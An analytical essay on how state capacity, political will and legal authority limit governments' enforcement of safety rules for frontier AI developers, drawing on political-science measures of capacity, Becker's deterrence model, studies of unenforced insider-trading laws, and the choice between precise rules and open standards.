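# State capacity as a limit on enforcing AI safety rules across jurisdictions

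## State capacity and the steps of enforcing an AI rule

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its own policies. Political scientists and economic historians use the idea to explain why some governments collect the taxes they levy and run the schools they promise while others with similar laws do not. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several governments have recently passed safety rules for companies that build advanced AI models, and officials must be able to apply those rules.

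Suppose two countries pass the same rule, which requires any company offering a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task and on which other firms build products) to assess and reduce the severe risks the model poses. In one country, the companies hire testers, hold back a release and change a product. In the other, they send the ministry a well-written document and change nothing else. This is mock compliance, the formal adoption of a rule without a change in behaviour. The second government may have lacked the capacity to do more. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define state capacity through a similar comparison. When two governments adopt the same policy for the same end, the one with higher capacity is more likely to get the result. But the second government might also have been able to enforce the rule and preferred not to, or its officials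 might have had no legal power to inspect the companies. An outsider who sees only the companies' behaviour cannot tell which explanation is right.

### What political scientists mean by state capacity

Much of the work on state capacity goes back to the sociologist Mann (1984), who distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and put political decisions into effect across its whole territory. Mann's example of a ruler with only despotic power is the Red Queen of the Alice stories, who can have anyone at hand beheaded, while people out of her sight are fairly safe. Leaders of modern democracies can order little on their own account, but their tax offices can assess and tax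 income at source, which by Mann's account no state could do before about 1850. He adds that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weak groups but, by historical standards, feeble against dominant ones. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) looks more like a dominant group than like a wage-earner.

A year later Skocpol, in *Bringing the State Back In*, asked what lets states carry out their official goals, "especially over the actual or potential opposition of powerful social groups". Her basic answer was control of the territory, loyal and skilled officials, and plenty of money. She also argued that capacity is relational, meaning that it depends on the strength of the other side. She drew on Alfred Stepan's study of Peru's military government, which explained the regime's uneven dealings with foreign companies in sugar, oil and manufacturing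 by comparing the state's technical and monitoring abilities in each industry with the companies' position. On this view a regulator may be able to enforce a rule against a ten-person firm selling a chatbot but not against the developer whose model runs inside it.

In their 2021 article *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman start from Mann's concept of infrastructural power and leave despotic power to the study of political regimes. They define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state: defending against outside threats, keeping internal order, providing the administration and basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They divide this ability into three dimensions.

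Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. Besides a tax law, it requires officials who can reach the population, keep records, trust their own collectors and pursue people who do not pay. Coercive capacity is the ability to make an unwilling party comply. Hanson and Sigman mostly mean armies, police and control of territory, but the equivalents for a software company are fines and exclusion from the market. Administrative capacity is the staff, skills, records and coordination a state uses to apply its rules, including those for business. Hanson and Sigman list technical competence as one of its ingredients. For AI, this report separately names technical capacity, the part of administrative capacity that lets a regulator independently examine a complex product such as an AI model.

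Lindvall and Teorell call the three-way split a category mistake. In their scheme, a state has resources, chiefly revenue, skilled staff and information, and uses them to make its policy instruments work. Coercion is then an instrument, administration is a resource, and extraction is a way of getting more resources. The objection is fair, and it helps explain why a state cannot simply make up for a shortage of one capacity with a surplus of another. For example, the power to impose large fines does not help officials who cannot find out who broke the rule.

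### How researchers measure it

Researchers cannot observe state capacity directly, partly because a state does not always use all it has, as Dincecco and Wang (2022) point out in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*. They infer it from indicators, of which Hanson and Sigman gathered 21. Some are statistics, such as tax revenue as a share of national income, the frequency of censuses, military spending per head and police officers per thousand people. Others are experts' ratings of the quality of the bureaucracy, the impartiality of public administration or the state's hold on its territory. The mix of taxes is also informative, because an income tax requires good records while a customs duty is easy to collect.

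From these signs they estimated a latent-variable model, which is a statistical estimate of something hidden from several things that researchers can see. For each indicator the model has an equation of the same form:

indicator score = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

The model gives each country one hidden capacity value per year and gives each indicator a weight for how closely it moves with that value. It estimates the capacities and weights that together best account for all the observed scores, and it returns a range of plausible values for each country and year. Missing data do limited harm because the model uses whichever indicators exist. At least six exist for 99 per cent of country-years, and the median is 12. The results depend heavily on the assumption that the link between an indicator and capacity is the same in every country and year, so a census counts for as much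 in 1965 as in 2010, according to Hanson and Sigman's codebook in *The State Capacity Dataset*. The index covers 177 states from 1960 to 2015 and runs from −2.31 to 2.96.

Hanson and Sigman also tried to estimate the three dimensions separately, but their model gave consistently stable results only with one hidden variable, not with two or three. They conclude that the dimensions support one another in practice, since revenue pays for officials and soldiers, and officials backed by force collect the revenue. That is plausible, but it leaves the index unable to show whether a rule fails because a state lacks administrators or because it lacks coercive power.

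The index correlates with the logarithm of income per head at 0.79. To check whether it captures anything beyond wealth, Hanson and Sigman used an experiment in which economists posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the postal service to return them. About 60 per cent came back. With income per head held constant, one extra point on the index was associated with about 21 percentage points more letters returned and a wait about 69 days shorter. The index therefore predicts how well clerks carry out a routine task under a rule when no minister is watching.

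The World Bank publishes the other standard measure, government effectiveness, as one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators. Jiang, Jain and colleagues, who revised the method in December 2025, describe it in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) as a measure of how households, firms and experts perceive public services, the civil service, the making and execution of policy, and the credibility of the government's decisions. The six indicators together draw on 35 sources, cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024, and are now scored from 0 to 100. Like Hanson and Sigman's model, the World Bank's treats each source as a noisy signal and gives more weight to sources that agree with one another. The Hanson and Sigman index correlates with an earlier edition of government effectiveness at 0.91. Some of that correlation arises because the two measures share some underlying data,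 which is why Hanson and Sigman left the World Bank's scores out of their 21 indicators.

Neither index measures technical capacity. The closest entries in Hanson and Sigman's codebook record whether a state takes a census, keeps civil registers and publishes a statistical yearbook. The rating of bureaucratic quality covers recruitment, training and freedom from political pressure. A state could do well on all of these without employing anyone who can test an AI model. The World Bank's definition of government effectiveness does not mention such skills, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that the scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms. The margins of error overlap in about 40 per cent of pairs of countries, and the World Bank advises users not to draw conclusions from such differences. The indexes can distinguish Singapore from Somalia, but two rich democracies with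 near-identical scores may differ greatly in the staffing of the office that handles AI.

This fits Skocpol's view that unevenness across policy areas might be among the most important facts about a state's power. She preferred to base any overall judgement on studies of particular sectors. Her view is compatible with Hanson and Sigman's finding that state capacities tend to occur together, because their indicators describe whole countries and provide little information about single agencies. But it leaves open how far a country's general competence carries over to a regulator that was set up last year and covers a subject the rest of the civil service has never handled.

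### Capacity, will and authority

Enforcement needs political will and legal authority as well as capacity. Political will is the wish of those in power to see a rule enforced, whether or not they have the means. Legal authority is the power the law gives an agency to act. Mann's Red Queen has ample will and authority but lacks capacity, since she cannot reach people who keep away from her. Skocpol's transport planners lack authority. An agency in charge of one region or one kind of transport is unlikely to produce a coordinated national system, however knowledgeable its staff. Low tax collection can reflect a lack of will. Hanson and Sigman note that among states with high extractive capacity, the amount of tax collected reflects a policy choice, so a government with an excellent revenue service may choose to collect little.

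AI regulators could face similar problems. An agency might have a statute and a supportive minister but no engineers, or engineers but no legal right to demand access to a model. It might have both engineers and access rights but work for a government that is reluctant to upset a developer about to build a data centre.

Hanson and Sigman give two reasons for separating a state's capacity from its decision to use it. First, researchers who judge capacity by its effects on society may mistake a choice not to use power for an inability to use it. A low rate of school enrolment, for example, may mean that the government cannot run schools or that it spent its money elsewhere. Second, those effects are often what researchers want to explain. Lindvall and Teorell also warn of this tautology. If researchers measured an AI regulator's capacity by the number of fines it issued, finding that capacity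 predicts enforcement would be circular, because fines are a form of enforcement. Lindvall and Teorell propose measuring a state's resources instead, namely revenue, staff and information, while accepting that a state can use them badly.

Capacity and political will are easier to separate in principle than in the data. Tax revenue and military spending depend on political preferences as well as ability, as Hanson and Sigman acknowledge in their codebook. Expert ratings have a different problem, because an expert who knows that a country has grown rich may rate its bureaucracy more highly. Present capacity also depends on past political choices. Lindvall and Teorell, following the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, describe governments as choosing at each moment between spending resources on present goals and investing them in the ability to pursue later ones. An AI office with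 six employees lacks capacity today, perhaps because nobody in power wanted it to have more when the budget was drawn up. In Skocpol's view, a shortage of means can also weaken the will to act, because officials mostly try to do what seems feasible with the resources they have.

### Seven steps from rule to conduct

The European Union's AI Act, for example, broadly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. To enforce this duty, a regulator must know which providers the rule covers, obtain documents and access to the model, test the provider's claims, establish a breach, impose a sanction, defend it in court, and check that the provider changed its conduct.

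Lindvall and Teorell argue that a state's resources multiply rather than add, so its overall capacity depends mainly on the weakest one. Enforcement steps work similarly. If an agency had an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of the seven steps, it would complete all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). With a 95% chance at each step, it would complete them about 70% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and many companies will comply long before the last one, but the calculation shows how modest weaknesses at each step can combine to leave a rule seldom enforced.

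**Knowing whom the rule covers** takes a traditional kind of administrative capacity, the ability to keep registers. A rule might apply to models above some amount of training computation or some number of users, and officials need to learn which companies have crossed the line and whether a modified version of another developer's model counts as a new one. If they rely on companies to come forward, their list will leave out those that don't comply. Lindvall and Teorell observe that a state can concentrate money and skilled staff in the capital but has to gather information across its whole territory. AI makes this harder because a developer can serve a country's users over the internet without an office or an employee there.

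**Obtaining documents and access** depends first on legal authority, because the company holds the risk assessments, test results and model, and will hand over what the law requires. Regulators also need coercive capacity to penalize refusal or delay. How useful the response is depends on administrative capacity, since officials must know which documents to request, protect commercial secrets, and understand what they receive. The level of access to the model also matters, since an official who can only query the public version, with all its safeguards running, learns less than one who can examine the underlying model.

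**Testing the claims** requires technical capacity. Suppose the company reports that its model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The regulator can accept the report, or it can repeat the tests and devise others, which takes engineers, computing power and people who know the biology. The testers need to be skilled because failing to draw a dangerous ability out of a model gives the same result as testing a model that lacks it. Extractive capacity pays for technical capacity, but money alone will not produce it quickly. Lindvall and Teorell describe human capital as something that states accumulate over time. Skocpol thought the best situation for a state was a steady flow of technically trained graduates into official careers with high enough status that the most ambitious stay. She wrote that this pattern is difficult to create where it does not already exist,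 and AI companies compete for the same graduates. A government without the staff can turn to reliance, which means using another regulator's assessment in place of its own, if another regulator has made one and will share it.

**Establishing a breach** requires engineers and lawyers to work together. The duty refers to severe risks and to reducing them, but sets no numerical threshold for either. Officials must say what a competent assessment would have contained, show that the company's fell short, and explain this in writing that a judge can follow. Lindvall and Teorell hold that a state cannot use coercion when it cannot tell who is complying. AI risk comes close to this case. A company that studied a danger and dealt with it may produce the same paperwork as one that studied it and did nothing, and because the worst harms are rare, a year without an accident does little to distinguish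 them.

**Imposing a sanction** depends mainly on coercive capacity, which here means the ability to reach a company's assets or customers. Police and soldiers matter little, and police numbers in Hanson and Sigman's data have almost no correlation with their overall index (0.03). The AI Act sets its largest fines as a share of worldwide turnover, and a threat to close the European market is serious. If a small country makes the same threat, the company may simply leave. This step also strains political will the most, because the government immediately faces the consequences, such as lost investment or the withdrawal of a popular product.

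**Defending the sanction in court** requires administrative capacity in the agency, meaning complete files, experienced lawyers and expert witnesses, and a budget that can outlast a rich opponent. It also requires competent, impartial courts outside the agency, for which the "law and order" rating among the 21 indicators is a rough guide. A government with great despotic power could skip this step and enforce the rule faster, but nobody independent would have checked the officials' facts.

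**Checking that conduct changed** requires the regulator to return to the company, because a company can pay a fine without improving its testing. Officials have to request documents and repeat tests, on a model that the company may have replaced since the case began, and this takes administrative and technical capacity that lasts for years. If the engineers who understood the first model have left to work for the company, the agency must hire replacements before it can run the tests.

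## Theories of weak enforcement

A company that knows how often its regulator fails at one of the seven steps can estimate what breaking a rule would cost. The economist Gary Becker gave that estimate its standard form in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). The essay treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice, in which a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and it fits the choices of companies at least as well as those of individual criminals.

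### The deterrence condition

For a company that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, Becker's idea reduces to one line. The company complies if

saving from evasion < chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Proper safety testing would cost it €60 million in staff, computing power and delay, so compliance is cheaper only if the chance of the full fine exceeds 10%. To impose the fine, the regulator must detect the breach, obtain the evidence, prove its case and defend the fine in court. If it succeeds half the time at each of the first three steps and 70% of the time at the last, the chance of a fine is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 8.75%. The expected fine is then €52.5 million, which is less than the cost of testing. If the regulator hires a few good engineers and detects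 60% of breaches instead of 50%, the chance rises to 10.5% and the expected fine to €63 million, so compliance becomes cheaper.

Because the chances multiply, adding ten percentage points raises the overall chance most at the weakest step. Raising the chance at the court stage from 70% to 80% would bring the overall chance to exactly 10% and leave the developer indifferent. The condition also has a threshold, which matters when looking for the effects of capacity in data. An agency could triple its overall chance from 2% to 6% without changing this developer's conduct.

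The example makes deterrence look easier than it is, because courts rarely allow the maximum fine. If the developer expects to pay half the maximum, the chance of being fined has to reach 20% to deter it. Delay also weakens the fine. A €600 million fine paid after five years of appeals is equivalent to about €373 million today for a company that discounts the future at 10% a year, which raises the required chance to 16%.

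Becker asked how much a society should spend on enforcement. He added up the harm from offences and the costs of catching and punishing offenders, and sought to minimise the total. Catching people takes the time of police and judges, while a fine mostly transfers money. So if offenders are indifferent to risk, a state can halve the chance of punishment, double the fine, deter just as well and save money. A regulator with only a 5% chance of punishing the hypothetical developer would need a fine of €1.2 billion, or 6% of turnover. Becker's reasoning also implies that some offences should go unpunished because enforcement would cost more than the harm it prevented. Rare enforcement therefore need not be a sign of incapacity, although a government that lacks engineers has an incentive to accept this explanation. Becker noted that a given level of enforcement costs less where staff are paid less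 and techniques, such as fingerprinting, are better. For AI, the equivalent technique would be a reliable test for dangerous abilities.

The simple condition omits several reasons to comply. Companies care about their reputation with customers and recruits. Many comply from habit, because they employ people whose job is to follow the rules and nobody calculates the odds. Becker put such influences into a catch-all variable that included a person's willingness to break the law. The condition also ignores exclusion from the market, which can cost a company more than any fine. A developer that earns €1 billion a year in the regulator's market and sees a 2% chance of losing that market for a year faces another €20 million of expected loss, enough to reverse the first result. In a country where it earns €50 million a year, the same threat adds only €1 million and evasion still pays.

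Most of these omitted factors favor compliance, so real firms should comply more than the calculation predicts. But some will comply more than others, and a rule that only scrupulous firms follow has its own effects.

### When an unenforced law does harm

Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) argue in *When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* that an unenforced law can be worse than no law, whereas Becker's condition alone would imply that it is useless but harmless. They give two conditions that together are enough to make it worse. The first is that lawmakers passed the law to solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all hold back but each gains more by not holding back. The second is that some people will obey even when nobody enforces the law, out of conscience, fear of what their circle would think, or dislike of even a small risk of punishment.

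Invented payoffs for two traders show the mechanism. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B obeys | B disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| **A obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **A disobeys** | 3.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without a law, traders A and B each do better by misbehaving whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. An enforced law gives both of them 3. Now suppose the law exists but nobody enforces it, and A obeys it anyway. B takes advantage and gets 3.5, while A gets nothing, compared with 2 in a market with no law. The total also falls, from 4 to 3.5, but this depends on the numbers chosen. If B got 4.5 instead, the total would rise, though A would still get nothing. Bhattacharya and Daouk accept this point. Their general argument establishes only that the law-abiding lose, and judging the effect on society as a whole requires some way of weighing their losses against the lawbreakers' gains.

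Bhattacharya and Daouk compare the problem of weak enforcement to gun control. A law against guns that nobody enforces disarms the people who respect laws, and the rest then arm themselves more heavily because their victims cannot shoot back. The comparison works because a gun endangers others and also protects its owner from them. They exclude pollution because it lacks the second feature. A factory's smoke harms the neighbours without shielding the factory from anyone else's smoke, so an owner who obeys an unenforced pollution law pays for a filter but is no more exposed to other people's smoke than before. Even partial obedience leaves the air cleaner.

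They chose insider trading, the buying and selling of shares by people who know something about the company that the public does not, as a case in which they could measure the overall harm. They measured it by the cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. Outsiders who fear that they are trading against insiders pay less for new shares, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money.

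In their model a new investment pays either +1 or −1 with equal probability. For every ordinary trader there are γ insiders, each with a tip that is right with probability q, and an insider can pay to make the tip perfect. With no law, all the insiders trade on imperfect tips. With an unenforced law, only a fraction f of them trade, but on perfect information. The discount at which companies have to sell their shares is then

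no law: (2q − 1) × γ / (1 + γ)

unenforced law: fγ / (1 + fγ)

If the tips are right 60% of the time, there is one insider for every two ordinary traders, and half of the insiders ignore the law, the discount is about 0.07 without a law and 0.20 with an unenforced one. If only a tenth of the insiders ignore the law, the discount with an unenforced law drops to about 0.05, so even an unenforced law is slightly better than no law.

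The result depends on the lawbreakers switching to perfect information. In the algebra, they switch because the model assumes they trade two shares each, while insiders in a market without a law trade one. Bhattacharya and Daouk instead attribute the switch to reduced competition, which lets each remaining insider earn enough to pay for better information. If the lawbreakers still traded one share each, information that was too expensive before the law would remain too expensive, and the discount would shrink because fewer insiders were trading. So in this model, an unenforced law does damage only if the people who ignore it misbehave more than they did before.

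To test the prediction, Bhattacharya and Daouk used monthly stock-market returns from 22 developed and 33 emerging markets between 1969 and 1998. They took the year each country passed an insider-trading law and the year of its first prosecution from their own 2002 study. They removed the part of each market's return that risk explains and tested how the rest varied with the law and with enforcement, controlling for exchange-rate risk, ease of trading and the opening of markets to foreigners. Because a government might pass a law in response to a rising cost of equity, they estimated the causes of the law and of its enforcement at the same time.

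In emerging markets, the cost of equity rose when a country had a law but did not enforce it, while in developed markets the effect was close to zero. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Enforcement was associated with a lower cost of equity in both groups. The estimated size is hard to believe, because at about 2.7 percentage points a month it exceeds the average return of almost all these markets. Two simpler statistical methods give effects in the same direction but smaller, at about 1.0 and 2.1 points.

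Support for the explanation is more mixed. Bhattacharya and Daouk used "emerging market" as a proxy for a place where many insiders ignore the law, so they also tried five more direct measures. Corruption and the intensity of capital controls gave the expected pattern. The share of foreign investors, the legal protection of small shareholders, and trust gave no significant result, possibly because the data for the last two came from a single year. When they studied the ease of trading instead of the cost of equity, an unenforced law made trading harder in developed countries too. Their measure of enforcement is also crude, because a country whose threat is so credible that nobody breaks the law will never prosecute, and so is classed with countries that make no effort to enforce it. They warn against passing such laws in corrupt countries without attending to enforcement, and say that their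 warning does not cover every law or every country.

### Do AI safety rules meet the conditions?

A rule that makes developers test a model for several months before release could fit the first condition. Suppose two developers would both prefer that both test thoroughly, but each can win customers by releasing early. Like guns and unlike smoke, early release then harms the rival and also protects the developer from a rival that does the same. The payoffs would resemble those in the table. Other AI duties look more like pollution control. A developer that reports accidents to a regulator or keeps records of its training data bears a cost, but it loses little ground to a competitor that does neither.

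The second condition seems likely to hold, because regulators have much more leverage over some developers than others. A listed company that sells to banks and hospitals has reason to respect even a weak regulator, while a small laboratory that releases its models for free from another continent has almost none. In Bhattacharya and Daouk's data, the proportion of people who ignore the law is roughly a feature of the country, but for AI it depends more on which developers, at home or abroad, serve the country's users.

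Still, the losers in their table are the other players, and AI safety rules exist mainly to protect the public. In a simple example, two careless developers have half the users each, and the total risk to the public is 1. One developer obeys an unenforced rule, which eliminates its share of the risk. If the other keeps its half of the users, the total falls to 0.5. If customers leave the obedient developer's slower product and the careless developer ends up with 80% of them, the total is 0.8. That outcome is unfair to the developer that obeyed, but the public is still safer than before. The public is worse off only if the careless developer also becomes more careless. With 80% of the users and 50% more risk per user, the total would be 1.2.

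Theory does not settle how a developer would respond if a rival slowed down to follow an unenforced testing rule. It might press its advantage and cut more corners, as insiders do under an unenforced ban on insider trading. But it might also relax, since it was rushing partly for fear of being overtaken. If developers usually relax, the rule puts careful developers at a disadvantage but still reduces danger somewhat. The argument that an unenforced rule is worse than none is therefore weaker for AI than for insider trading, at least where the harm falls on outsiders. Either way, the careful developer has a legitimate complaint and may stop being careful.

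### What kind of rule suits a weak regulator

The theories so far take the rule as fixed and vary only its enforcement, but a government that knows it is weak can also choose a different rule. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) came to this idea by studying why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* argues that large companies had learned to subvert the courts, sometimes by bribing judges, but also through better lawyers, political pressure and years of delay.

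In one model of weak enforcement, a company can always escape a penalty by spending a certain amount on subversion. A fine above that amount deters nobody, because the company will pay for the escape instead. A method of enforcement can therefore work only if the fine it needs is smaller than the cost of subversion. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs €60 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%, and that an inspector notices a missing precaution half the time. If fines are the company's only incentive to take the precaution, a fine for every accident would have to be at least €1 billion, while a fine for a missing precaution found by the inspector would have to be at least €120 million.

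| Method | When the company pays | Smallest fine that works |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | An inspector finds the precaution missing | €120 million |
| Negligence | An accident happens and the precaution was missing | €600 million |
| Strict liability | An accident happens, whatever the company did | €1 billion |

If subverting the system costs the company €2 billion, all three methods work, and Glaeser and Shleifer prefer liability because it does not force precautions on companies that have no use for them. If subversion costs €300 million, only regulation works. If it costs €100 million, none of the methods works, and they advise the government to leave the market alone, since a rule would fail to prevent the harm and companies would waste money subverting it. Even at €300 million, regulation forces precautions on companies that gain nothing from them. If half the regulated companies are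 in that position, the rule is worth having only if an accident would do more than €2 billion of damage.

They draw the scale effect from American history. In 1888 a modestly sized Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. As companies grew, the sums at stake grew too, but the cost of subverting a court did not, so lawsuits that had worked against small firms stopped working. Their modern examples come from eastern Europe. Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 under pressure from Western donors. It was too weak to take on the big enterprises, so it compiled lists of small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to be removed. Poland and the Czech Republic had similar incomes in the 1990s, but Poland adopted strict securities rules with an independent commission while the Czechs relied on their courts. The Polish stock market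 grew quickly and the Czech one collapsed amid fraud. Two countries can't prove much, but the outcomes are in the direction the model predicts.

The argument undercuts Becker's proposal to save on enforcement by imposing rare but enormous fines, because those are the penalties a company will spend most to escape. It also suggests that liability alone is a poor defence against the worst AI risks. If a missing safeguard creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the fine or damages would have to reach €60 billion to justify a €60 million precaution. That is three times the turnover of the hypothetical developer, which would go bankrupt long before paying.

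Regulation beats liability in this model only if checking for the precaution is fairly cheap and reliable. Glaeser and Shleifer's examples are safety equipment and warning labels, which an inspector can see. An inspector can't see at a glance whether a developer tested a model properly. If the chance of noticing a violation falls from 50% to 5%, the smallest useful fine rises to €1.2 billion and regulation loses its advantage over liability. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, objects more broadly that private interests can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is better in general.

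Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, in *The New Comparative Economics*, consider the same choice across a wider range of options. They argue that every society suffers losses from disorder, meaning harm that private parties do to one another, and from dictatorship, meaning harm done by the state and its officials. Moving from market discipline to private lawsuits, then regulation, then state ownership reduces losses from disorder but increases losses from dictatorship. The paper calls the curve of best available combinations the institutional possibility frontier. Its position varies by country, which they attribute to "civic capital", a society's ability to get its members to cooperate. Its slope also varies. Where government is effective and open to scrutiny, additional state power removes a lot of disorder and causes little abuse, so heavier regulation makes sense. On this view, a government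 with weak institutions that copies a strong government's rules is aiming for a combination of disorder and dictatorship that it cannot achieve.

Djankov and colleagues also describe a mixed strategy that might suit a country with decent courts and few engineers. The government writes a specific rule, for example that a company issuing shares must disclose certain facts, and leaves investors to sue if it does not. Investors then have to prove only that a required fact was missing, not that the company was careless, and there is less room to persuade or bribe the judge. An AI version might require developers to publish the results of named tests before release, and let customers sue when the results are missing or false. It is easy to prove that results are missing, but proving them false is harder and again requires somebody who can run the test. The strategy also has a political drawback,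 because large firms may welcome detailed rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which sets a specific requirement, from a standard, which states an aim and leaves officials and judges to decide what it demands in each case. "Run these six tests before release" is a rule, while "take adequate measures against severe risks" is a standard. The Hamburg scholar Hans-Bernd Schäfer linked the choice between them to state capacity. In *Sistemas jurídicos basados en reglas como sustituto del capital humano* (2001), first published in English, he treats rules as a substitute for human capital, the skill and training of a country's people. Applying a standard takes well-qualified, loyal judges and officials and extensive information, while applying a precise rule takes less of each. He therefore advises poor countries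 to lean towards rules and loosen them as their courts and administrations improve. The American judge Richard Posner gave modernising countries much the same advice, preferring relatively precise rules both to open standards and to heavy spending on the judiciary.

A precise rule can save staff time because the regulator does the hard thinking once. If a rule takes 20 staff-years to write and half a staff-year to apply in each case, while a standard takes 2 to write and 3 to apply, the rule takes less staff time in total from the eighth case onwards. A land office or a traffic court easily handles that many cases. A regulator of frontier developers may have fewer than eight companies to supervise, and if the technology changes so fast that it must rewrite the rule every year, it will never make up the time spent writing it. The argument for precise rules is stronger for the many ordinary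 businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, whose cases resemble one another.

Precise AI rules have two further weaknesses. Writing a good one takes the same scarce engineers as applying a standard, though a small country can copy the text from a larger one. A fixed list of tests also shows companies the minimum they must do, which encourages mock compliance, where a developer passes every listed test and ignores dangers the list omits. But when an agency without expertise enforces a vague duty, the company can decide for itself what counts as adequate. A weak regulator is therefore choosing between a rule that companies can game and a standard that it cannot apply. I expect the rule to be the better choice more often than AI specialists, who see its gaps most clearly, would like.

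Making a law precise does not ensure that it is enforced. In Bhattacharya and Daouk's opening example, Pakistan had an unambiguous ban on insider trading but had prosecuted nobody under it by the end of 1998. The United States was the first country to enforce a law against insider trading, although its cases rest on a general ban on fraud that does not contain the words "insider trading".

### Copying the form of institutions

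Pakistan's law was one of many with similar wording. Bhattacharya and Daouk point out that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and others were urging their members to adopt securities laws, and they call the method "cut and paste". The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call the general pattern isomorphic mimicry, meaning that a state adopts the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. This is mock compliance by governments. A lender or trading partner can easily check that a country has a statute and an agency with a website. Finding out whether the agency has ever made a company change its behaviour takes much longer, so a government under outside pressure earns most of the credit just by passing the law and setting up the agency.

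Djankov and colleagues trace an older version to conquest. Napoleon's armies and the European empires carried their legal systems abroad, and a system that balanced disorder against state abuse at home did not necessarily do so in a colony. Professional knowledge is part of what fails to transfer. *Don't Forget the Lawyers*, an article on legal reform, describes lawyers as the carriers of "legal human capital", which a legal system uses to interpret its statutes and adapt them to local conditions. A country that imports a duty to assess "systemic risk" from an AI model gets the wording without the guidance, past cases and habits of people who have argued over it, which give the phrase its meaning.

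One reply is that every working institution began as rules on paper. Glaeser and Shleifer's model takes the cost of subverting justice as given, but they acknowledge that laws can raise it by improving a state's capacity to enforce or by making enforcement harder to subvert. Posner describes a virtuous cycle in which modest legal reform speeds up growth, and growth pays for more ambitious reform. Bhattacharya and Daouk's data on insider-trading laws lend the reply some support. Of the 53 countries in their sample that had such a law, 35 had brought a first prosecution by the end of 1998, some after a long delay. Sweden took 19 years, Malaysia 23 and the United States 27, from 1934 to 1961.

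Mexico's law, however, dates from 1975 and had produced no prosecution 23 years later. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether early statutes helped the successful countries build their capacity, or whether those countries were growing more capable anyway and would have enforced a newer law just as well. Bhattacharya and Daouk assume that investors expect a new law to be enforced and that this expectation fades with each year without enforcement. If companies' expectations fade in the same way, a later attempt to enforce the old law starts from a worse position than a new law would. This is one possible source of hysteresis, the tendency of countries with weak past regulation to gain little from a new rule.

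A law is more likely to build an agency's capacity if it assigns work the agency can already do, such as administering duties to register models and report accidents. The agency can start this work with clerks and add engineers later. These duties also produce the records that later cases depend on, and they put honest developers at little disadvantage against dishonest rivals. A duty to delay release until testing is complete is much riskier to pass early, because it puts developers who comply at a heavy disadvantage and the agency learns nothing from those who don't.

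## Cross-country statistics on law and enforcement

If a law works only where someone enforces it, countries with the same law should see different results depending on how they enforce it. Economists have looked for this pattern mostly in stock markets, where laws and prosecutions have public dates and share prices register the results. They usually fit some version of one equation to data from several dozen countries:

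outcome = a + b × law + c × capacity + d × (law × capacity) + other differences + error

Here b is the effect of the law in a country with no capacity to enforce it, c is the effect of capacity in a country without the law, and d is how much the law's effect increases with each extra unit of capacity. The belief that enforcement makes rules work is a claim about d. Most of the studies below estimate only b or c, so they test that belief indirectly.

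### Insider-trading laws and the first prosecution

*The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) reports that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had a law against insider trading by the end of the 1990s, but prosecutors had brought a case in only 38. Before 1990, only 34 countries had such a law and only nine had prosecuted anyone.

The cost of equity did not change after a country introduced its insider trading law, but it fell by about 5% on average after the first prosecution. Bhattacharya and Daouk controlled for several other influences, and their later study of unenforced laws also linked enforcement to cheaper capital. In the equation, b was close to zero and the benefit appeared in d.

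Because the comparison is within the same country before and after an event, permanent features such as its legal tradition are unlikely to explain the result. Other changes made at the same time are a bigger problem, since a government that has decided to prosecute insiders may also be tightening its accounting rules or trying to attract foreign investors. A single case also can't deter many traders through punishment alone. Investors probably took it as a sign that the regulator was now willing and able to act, and if so, the benefit could fade when no further cases followed.

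*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, a study of 48 countries from 1980 to 2003, looks at the same event but a different outcome. It measures how much of a share's price movement is specific to the company and not shared with the rest of the market, which economists treat as a sign of how much company news prices contain. After the first enforcement, prices became more informative mainly in developed markets. In emerging markets they did not change significantly, because insiders' trades had been an important way for company news to reach prices, and that contribution largely disappeared. The cost of equity in emerging markets still fell, since enforcement made some private information public. So countries with poor legal institutions got part of the benefit of enforcement, and whether the policy looks successful there depends on which outcome is measured.

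Price informativeness is an awkward measure of enforcement. Pagnotta (2023), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, studied 530 investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, around two events that changed the penalties insiders could expect. Insiders who faced greater legal risk traded earlier and less aggressively, and concentrated on more valuable tips, much as Becker would predict. But when informed people trade less, prices may contain less information, so a regulator that deters insider trading can score worse on this measure.

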